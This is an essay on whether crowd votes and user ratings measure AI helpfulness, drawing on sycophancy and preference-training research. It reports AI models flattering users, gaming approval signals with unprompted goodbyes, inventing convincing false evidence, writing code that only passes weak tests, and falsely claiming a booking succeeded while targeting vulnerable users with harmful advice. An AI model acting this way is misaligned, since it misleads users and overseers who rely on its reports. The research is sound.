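Specialists might notice wrong answers, so one remedy is to have them vote. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 102 researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. In 400 comparisons, a second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time. When researchers judged the same pair again at least two weeks later, they repeated their choice 94% of the time, so few of these votes can have been careless.

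Votes tracked the quality of citations much better on SciArena than on Search Arena. On SciArena, the number of citations had a weight of only 0.039. Supporting citations helped an answer, with a weight of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it by about the same amount. The voters' expertise probably explains some of the difference between the sites. But SciArena also removed bold text and bullet points and gave both models the same 30 extracts from papers, and anyone who asks about the literature is likely to care about sources. Isolating the effect of expertise would require showing the same pairs of answers to researchers and laypeople.

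Specialists may also be unable to judge answers outside their field. Three of SciArena's creators reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community and couldn't assess 17 because they didn't know the subject. They judged 9% of the other 133 to be wrong.

There is only weak evidence that giving voters more time would help them spot wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent checking claims had a correlation of only 0.1 with their accuracy. That may understate the benefit of more time, since people spend longer on harder claims. Giving voters the relevant facts might help more. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators had the relevant source text in front of them when they compared answers. They saw no difference in 39 of 96 comparisons. In 72% of the other 57, they preferred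 the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct. The study had no group without the source text, so it can't show how much the text helped.

Extra time may not make people agree more on questions of opinion. Zhao, Rush and Goyal gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering out voters who disagree with the majority would therefore remove thoughtful people along with careless ones.

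An expert panel also doesn't know what the user was trying to do. Surge AI tries to solve this in Antidote by having experts grade answers to questions from their own past, often when they already know the outcome. A rater who lived near Latham, New York, found that one model had invented most of the restaurants in its advice on where to move. Specialists who opened the links in an answer about dopamine found real papers that had nothing to do with the claims. Voters on Search Arena seem to have missed errors like these. But experts ask different questions from the people who most need help. A cardiologist asking about a heart drug wants a different answer from a patient who has just been prescribed it, and may not notice that the patient would struggle to follow the answer.

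Expert evaluation also takes a lot of time, and experts agree more about whether a point is correct than about how significant it is. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging reviews of 82 papers. When two of them assessed the same point, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time, partly because most points were correct. They agreed only moderately on how significant a point was. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as something to study rather than noise to remove.

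Experts could instead mark the false claims in each answer before the user picks one, so that the choice is informed. An invented restaurant might not bother someone who only wanted a feel for the area, but it would matter a great deal to someone who planned to meet a client there.

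## Do voters reward agreement and flattery?

Voters may find their own mistakes especially hard to notice. Suppose a cook tells a chatbot that garlic in oil keeps for weeks at room temperature, and asks what else to put in the jar. One answer agrees and suggests chilli and rosemary, while another warns that the jar could give her botulism. If she votes for the first, she rewards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the response should correct or qualify what they said.

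If she had said that garlic in oil belongs in the fridge, agreeing with her would have been correct. A study of sycophancy therefore has to establish whether the user was right. Suppose 100 users each make a claim, 80 of them are right, and every voter cares only about the truth. Answers that agree with the user will win 80 of the 100 contests, and a researcher who counted only agreement would wrongly conclude that voters prefer flattery.

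It is harder to say who is right when a user describes a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the term "social sycophancy" for approving of a user's actions or self-image, where there is often no fact to check. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum had voted that the poster had. On average, eleven AI models responded that the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of cases. The forum's verdict is only an opinion, but it comes from people with no stake in the dispute.

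### The original evidence

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) made the idea that human feedback teaches flattery widely known. Others had suspected it, but this team, based mainly at the AI company Anthropic, looked for it in the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which paid workers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a weight for each feature, much as style control does for length and formatting. The weights predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs left out of the fitting. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was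 consistently among the strongest. Being truthful also helped.

The calculation gives agreement the same weight whether the user was right or wrong. It also counts matching a user's preferences as agreement, which may just mean writing the kind of poem she asked for. Some of the effect could therefore come from warranted agreement. Including truthfulness as a separate feature reduces this problem, but only to the extent that GPT-4 could tell which answer was more truthful.

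A second test used 266 common misconceptions, so the team knew that the user was wrong. They had a model write persuasive answers that agreed with the misconceptions, keeping the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access compared these with answers that corrected the user and explained why. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It did so 95% of the time across all misconceptions when the correction came without an explanation.

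The workers judging these answers weren't the people who held the misconceptions, so the test measured whether people believe well-written falsehoods, not whether they like answers that agree with them.

Optimisation also had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But this form of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

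### Checking the user's claim

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judged users' claims as well as the answers in three preference datasets: Chatbot Arena votes, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. For Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, people in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user had made a claim.

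An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled each claim as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or unverifiable. It then scored how much each answer agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit endorsement. The net gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

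| Dataset | Net gap | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Equally agreeable | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

The more agreeable of two answers won about 59% of the time in both Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% in Community Alignment. Arena voters did prefer agreement, but only modestly, and much of that preference appeared where agreeing was reasonable. The next table shows the net gap for several kinds of claim.

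| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Arena's worst result is the 23.4-point gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. These claims include cases like the Reddit disputes, where a user has treated somebody badly and wants to hear otherwise. The gap was nearly as large on contested moral claims, so Arena's voters seem to like agreement on moral matters whether or not the user has a good case.

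It is easy to read too much into that figure. The scale counts a gentle correction as more agreeable than a blunt one, so a voter who prefers the gentle one adds to the gap even if both answers tell her she is wrong. The researchers also didn't adjust for other differences between the answers, such as length or general quality. They reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, so if this one barely qualified, its margin of error could be as large as 19 points.

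A stricter measure counts only answers that failed to challenge a claim they should have challenged. In 10.9% of Arena votes, only the preferred answer had this fault, and in 8.8% only the other answer did. So when just one answer had the fault, it won about 55% of the time. Voters clearly disliked the opposite fault, challenging a user who is right. When only one answer did this, it lost about three times out of four.

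The AI grader makes all these figures less certain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared its verdicts on 299 answers with the majority view of three of the paper's authors, and 92% matched. In all 24 mismatches, only the grader found inappropriate agreement, so it probably exaggerates how common the fault is. Two other AI graders often disagreed with it about which of two answers was more agreeable, but produced similar overall gaps for Arena (9.2 and 10.2 points). For moral claims, the grader also has to judge who is in the wrong, and its values may differ from the voters'.

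The researchers did this work at Meta, which trains its own assistants and so has an interest in whether preference data is to blame for flattery. Three of them also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best result. Neither fact makes the numbers wrong, and the team has published its code, but an outside team should repeat the comparison.

### What this does to the argument

These results weaken the simple version of the critics' argument, that people always reward flattery. Much of the apparent preference for flattery was a preference for answers that agreed with users who were right. An assistant that learned from Arena votes to stop contradicting users when they are right would be more helpful.

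Community Alignment also suggests that people don't inevitably reward unwarranted agreement. Its gap was small even in the English data, at only 0.7 points, so language doesn't explain the result. But it differed from Arena in its participants, its prompts and the number of answers offered, and nobody knows yet which of these differences was responsible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena's voters pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's participants may judge with values in mind. Among participants in the United States, the gap was still 10.1 points on invalid factual claims, though this figure comes from only 375 comparisons.

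This evidence supports human feedback in general more than it supports Arena. If a different procedure nearly removes the preference for agreement, a developer who trains on Arena votes can't justify a model's tendency to agree by saying it's simply what people want.

Critics can also reply that a small preference is enough to do damage once a developer trains on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens. Suppose a reward model gives answers that agree with a false belief a bonus of *b* on average, and the scores of agreeing and correcting answers are otherwise spread in the same way. If β is the optimisation pressure, then in an idealised version of training

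new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βb)

Arena's 10.9% against 8.8% corresponds to a bonus of about 0.21. If an assistant agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, training on the same slight voter preference raises that to 24% with β at 1, 42% with β at 5, and 68% with β at 10.

The calculation assumes that the bonus applies to every false belief, but reward models don't always favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, with 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and correction more common on the rest. So optimisation can reduce sycophancy on most questions while making it worse on a large minority. It also has little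 effect when the assistant almost never endorses the false belief, because there are few agreeing replies to favour.

The researchers also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, as Arena's voters do, because they may believe a mistake in the prompt. They didn't test this, but a developer could by asking other people to judge the same pairs.

Replacing voters with an AI judge wouldn't necessarily help. In another part of the Meta study, an AI model wrote grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that the team chose because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Some instructions told the judge to reward answers that validated the user's views. A small Llama model trained on these instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite of each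 value. Values picked at random moved the rate in both directions.

An assistant can also become more sycophantic after training. The same team gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user just before a message designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Such agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points, ranging from almost no change for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o mini. A developer who finds flattery in an assistant therefore can't assume that votes caused it.

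### What people ask for and what they rate highly

People say they want honesty from AI. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Naveed and Fain then tested how people rate an assistant that puts accuracy first.

They made four assistants from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its standing instructions. The "objective" assistant was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The baseline had no special instructions. The "soft-sycophantic" assistant was told to look for reasons the user might be right and raise concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" one was told to agree even when the facts contradicted the user. All four scored 53 to 54% on a general knowledge test, so the instructions hardly affected their knowledge. The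 assistants differed when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer.

In the first of two experiments, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the assistants. They rated that assistant on five-point scales, and the table shows how much higher each rating was than the objective assistant's, after statistical adjustment.

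| Assistant | Correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective assistant about half a point less than the baseline. The assistant that was most accurate under pressure was the least popular, as critics of crowd voting would expect.

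But the participants discussed matters of opinion, so they never chose a false answer over a true one. The accuracy figures come from a separate test on factual questions. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the assistant expressed it, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge. A developer could win back people who disliked a cold manner by making the assistant more tactful, but she could win back people who disliked disagreement itself only by making it less honest.

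The second experiment suggests that a more agreeable assistant may not have cost people much, at least on an easy task. Another 198 people wrote emails and revised them with an assistant's feedback. Those with the objective assistant added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with nine for those with the baseline assistant, but an AI grader found no clear difference in the quality of the final emails.

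The two sycophantic assistants scored no better than the baseline, so extra flattery didn't make people like the assistant more. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found much the same with 1,510 people who consulted chatbots about choices such as how to invest money. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported what the user was already inclined to do. People found a version that raised this share to 77% very slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

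People favour agreement when the alternative is less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had people discuss disputes with an assistant that either sided with them or didn't. Participants rated the answers of the assistant that sided with them 9% higher in quality and trusted it more, though it also left them less willing to make amends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without telling them which was which. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one.

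These experiments suggest that approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's assistants, then levels off. Votes would then push a blunt assistant to become more agreeable, but would do little to make an already agreeable one more so. This somewhat helps the case for using votes, but the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini already ended up with the wrong answer on about 40% of questions under pressure.

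### When people want support

Defenders can reply that someone who chooses a supportive answer may have wanted support. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people seem to have known what kind of assistant they were choosing. Those who chose the sycophantic one tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

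In a separate experiment with 228 people, however, participants said in advance that emotional support and validation mattered much more from someone close to them than from an AI. For practical advice, the source made no clear difference. These statements aren't necessarily a better guide than choices made after trying the assistants, because people may not know how much they will value sympathy until they receive it.

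The reply is strongest when there is nothing to correct. A man who writes that he feels guilty because he was at work when his father died isn't asking anyone to check a claim. The Meta study's grader counts sympathy as sycophancy only if the answer also endorses something it should have questioned. Arena's votes also depended partly on what users seemed to want. Voters favoured agreeable answers more strongly when users seemed to want agreement, but slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points, when users invited criticism and their claim was invalid.

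It is much weaker when the user will act on a false belief. The cook with the garlic may enjoy hearing that she is right, but she presumably cares more about not poisoning her guests. Unless she knew about the risk, her vote for the agreeable answer doesn't show what she wanted. Someone who asks whether her business plan is sound is also asking for a judgement, and praise she would have received for any plan doesn't give her one.

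Quarrels raise a further problem because the other person doesn't vote. Even if a user knows she is in the wrong and still prefers an answer that takes her side, her preference doesn't settle what the assistant should tell her about how to treat someone else. Quarrels are also where Arena's voters favoured agreement most.

An assistant can often offer both support and correction. In one worked example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and a tenant's daughter has developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to open several accounts and wreck the landlord's ratings. Both sample answers express sympathy. The sycophantic one encourages posting across several platforms, while the better one points out that reviews from multiple accounts would be fake, and suggests posting one honest review with evidence and reporting the problem to the housing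 authorities.

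## What happened when developers optimised for votes and approval?

Whether an assistant learns to combine support with correction depends on how its developer trains it. To test the effect of that training, researchers can compare a model before and after its developer optimised it for approval, and see whether anything besides approval improved. Studies of past votes can't show this effect, because Goodhart's law applies only when a measure is being optimised.

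Companies have optimised for votes and approval with millions of users, but they usually change several things at once and publish few details. Researchers can change one thing at a time, but most have worked with small models, and some have used other AI models in place of users.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model on April 5, 2025, and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard. That score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta hadn't released. People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that the Arena version wrote longer, chattier answers full of emoji.

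LMArena responded in a statement that Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced on April 8. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of that model's contests so that people could judge the answers, and said it would update its policies to prevent similar confusion. It also added the released version to the site, where it entered in 32nd place, behind models that were many months old.

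The 30-place gap shows how far tuning for voters can move a model up the ranking. It doesn't show that the experimental version was less helpful. Nobody asked the voters to choose again after checking the facts, or followed up on how either version's advice worked out for them. If the chatty answers were better, Meta gave the public the worse model. LMArena's later adjustment for emoji and tone lowered the experimental version's rank, so presentation probably explains some of its lead. Counting the factual errors in both versions' answers to the same prompts would be a better test of helpfulness than comparing their ranks.

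The advertised score misled people who chose Maverick because it was second on the leaderboard, since the model they got ranked much lower with voters.

### The dispute over private testing

The experimental Maverick was one of many unreleased models on the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later that month, Singh and colleagues counted 27 from Meta on the main leaderboard in March, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that can read images. They found ten from Google between January and March, and none from academic labs.

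Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

The paper uses a simulation to estimate how many points a lab could gain by choosing the best of several versions. Its results are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions but about 50 from testing 20. In a test on the real site, two different versions of a Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between.

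LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen this difference arbitrarily. It estimated that private testing adds around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

A rough calculation suggests that luck alone could explain the 11 points. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about six points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high. The earlier figure of 20 points for 27 identical copies assumed wider margins of error. But the versions in the simulation by Singh and colleagues also differed in how much voters liked them. If a lab picks a version that people really prefer, new votes won't remove its lead. LMArena doesn't consider that lead a distortion,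 because it thinks a good benchmark should help labs find their best model.

LMArena agreed to label a released model's score "provisional" if the lab tested more than ten models in parallel before the release. The label stays until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. These votes correct a score that was high by chance, provided they replace or outnumber the old ones, but they don't correct one that is high because voters overrate the model's tone.

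The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were secret. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any lab could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it also promised to "explicitly state" that every lab may test several versions, which suggests the old wording had left some labs unsure.

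### What Arena data is worth

Labs also receive data from the site, since users' prompts are sent to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. LMArena said the paper put open models' share at only 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about definitions. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Models whose makers publish the trained model but not everything used to build it account for another 29.7%, which brings the total to almost 39%.

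To see how much such data could help a lab, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They tested each copy on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to choose between the copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
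|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% that became the paper's best-known number. LMArena correctly objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that a lab could make the same gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation comes from comparing existing models and might not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts.

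The gain is still large, and part of it may come from repetition. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. They took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that training on Arena data teaches a model to do well on Arena without making it better in general. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't measure whether a model gets better at writing emails or explaining a recipe. The experiment shows that Arena data made the model better at answering Arena's users, as judged by an AI, and barely changed its general knowledge.

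### Unfair to rivals or bad for users?

Most of the evidence in *The Leaderboard Illusion* concerns fairness between companies. A small lab with one entry has a real grievance if a rival can make 27 attempts and publish only one. But an 11-point error hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot, because it means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%.

Fair rules wouldn't protect users, because even if every lab could test 27 versions and had to publish all the scores, each could still release the version that voters found most charming. If votes are a good guide to helpfulness, private testing could even benefit users by helping labs find better models, while harming competitors. Showing that some labs had an advantage on Arena therefore doesn't prove that chasing votes made their assistants worse.

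### The GPT-4o update

At almost the same time, ratings inside ChatGPT led to the best-known case of harm to users. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

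OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

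User approval then helped the model pass its final checks. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard test results also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

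For two days after the release, the company watched how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

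This episode is strong evidence that approval can mislead a developer, because people who tried the model early liked it, but OpenAI decided within days that it was bad for users. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things together and hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. A thumbs-up also differs from a crowd vote, since the user rates a single answer and knows which company made it.

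People who favour user feedback can point out that it also helped OpenAI find the problem. But that feedback came after many more people had used the model in their everyday lives, often over several conversations, so it was closer to an informed choice than the early ratings were. An Arena vote is more like the early ratings because it usually follows a single answer.

### Did training on preferences cause the flattery?

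OpenAI's account can't separate the effects of each training stage, but some developers publish their models at every stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three such models to find out when sycophancy appears. Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, then to imitate good answers, and then to favour the better of two answers. The paper measured sycophancy after each stage by testing whether the model drops a correct answer when a user objects, whether it echoes a user's opinions, and whether it protects a user's self-image when giving advice.

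On the advice test, scores rose from 41–53% before the imitation stage to 75–84% after it. Preference training then changed them by no more than four percentage points. Across the three models and three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and reduced it or made no difference in the other five. Yang and colleagues conclude that the examples developers choose for imitation are more to blame for sycophancy than people's preferences.

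The finding makes it harder to blame flattery on preference training in general, but it is weaker evidence about crowd votes, because the developers of these three models built their preference data largely from other AI models' answers and judgements. Much of the material for the imitation stage also came from existing chatbots, so the new models could have copied habits those chatbots had learned from human ratings. To test the effect of votes, researchers would need to take one model after the imitation stage and train copies of it with and without vote data.

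### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta ran a similar comparison using its own users' reactions, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart, then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

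The developers made three versions with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the reward for hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They collected at least a million prompts for each version and assigned users to versions at random, so the comparison isolates the effect of optimising for approval.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
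|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Training for hearts increased them, mostly in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The replies became more cheerful but not longer. People often give a heart to a friendly message at the end of a conversation, so the version with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving. It said goodbye repeatedly to one user who typed gibberish several times. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

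The goodbyes are an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. Satisfied people tended to thank the chatbot and leave, but saying goodbye doesn't make anyone satisfied.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages mean little because the score, like an Arena score, has no natural zero. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.25 drop at the higher weight implies that Meta's trained raters would prefer the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% at the lower weight. The gain in hearts is also small in absolute terms, at 28 more per 100,000 messages.

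The lower-weight version is the better case for using approval. Its gain in hearts could be anywhere from 1 to 19%, but it was only slightly less helpful and the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes. Hearts were also somewhat connected with satisfaction. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later, though people who enjoy a product would probably do both anyway.

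Hearts gave Meta very little information about whether answers were true. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone. They recommend using it with separate checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Unlike Meta's test, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what approval training does to mistakes. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

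The researchers trained small models with three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed two very simple tests, which was roughly how the researchers had seen people check code. They then paid 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience to judge the models' work, with a bonus for correct judgements. The table shows how often these people approved of wrong answers before and after training.

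| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. On the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting themselves. On the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people tried, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test.

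This is the most direct evidence against training on crowd votes, because one of the rewards came from Arena's own data. The errors got past people as well as the reward model. When a model has only found a flaw in its reward model, a developer can catch it by reading a few answers, but that doesn't work when the answers also convince the reader.

Wen and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. About three quarters of the readers made more mistakes after the models were trained on Arena votes, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. Readers put at least as much effort into judging answers as they had before the training. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the training method.

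The conditions did favour deception. The readers had three minutes to check an answer against a passage that would take about 15 minutes to read. Even before the models were trained on Arena votes, the readers misjudged about 41% of answers, so they were already poor at spotting errors. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and were old even in 2024. A model that can easily find the right answer has less to gain from defending a wrong one. The results apply best to tasks that are hard for the model and slow for the user to check, and people still give many such tasks to today's much stronger models.

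### Training on Arena-style votes in 2026

A newer experiment with crowd votes had a better outcome. In RSI Arena, ten AI agents used votes to improve their own assistants. In the second stage, Huang and colleagues gave each agent 213 to 276 contests to learn from.

Eight of the ten assistants gained with voters against the fixed reference model after adjustment for length and formatting. The median gain was 28 points, enough to win about 54% of votes against the earlier version. Six also improved on the benchmarks, though the median improvement was only 2% of the gap between the untrained model and the reference model. There was no clear relationship between gains with voters and changes on the benchmarks. If the agents had won votes at the expense of ability, the assistants that gained most with voters should have lost ground on the benchmarks.

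One assistant did become less safe. The agent running on MiniMax M3.1 Flash raised its assistant's rating by 68 points, but the assistant's score on a test of how much useful help it gives with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agent's instructions for the original task hadn't mentioned safety. The assistant's benchmark progress also fell by 18 percentage points, but mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs expected.

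It isn't clear how much of this came from the votes, because the agents could also use other data and there was no control group that got three more days without feedback. A few hundred votes also put much less pressure on a model than a long training run with millions would. The experiment suggests that light use of votes can please users without making a model less capable, which fits the results for the version of Meta's chatbot trained with the lower weight on hearts.

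### Vulnerable users

An average across all users can hide harm to a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another AI model (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The simulated users wanted help with things like booking a flight or resisting the urge to take drugs.

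The assistant learned to do whatever earned a thumbs-up. When its booking tool failed, it told users that it had booked their trip. In the conversations modelled on therapy, some users gave a thumbs-up when the assistant encouraged them to give in to temptation, and it learned to encourage them. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, it learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave everyone else sensible advice. A developer looking at average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong, and the models often did no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training.

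The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in safety training improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful advice. They also used another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but it then began talking users out of their trips instead of admitting that the tool had failed.

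The study used only simulated users, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harmful answers. It therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. The risk is probably greater for ratings inside a personal assistant than for votes on Arena, because an assistant with a memory may have stored a lot about the person rating it, while a model on Arena usually receives a single prompt from a stranger. Training on Arena votes could still teach a model to respond to clues in the prompt, such as signs that the user is lonely or wants reassurance.

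### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a setting closer to an arena, where two messages compete and an audience picks one. They trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 different people. The models learned from the messages that most of this audience preferred, and in one version of the training they also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

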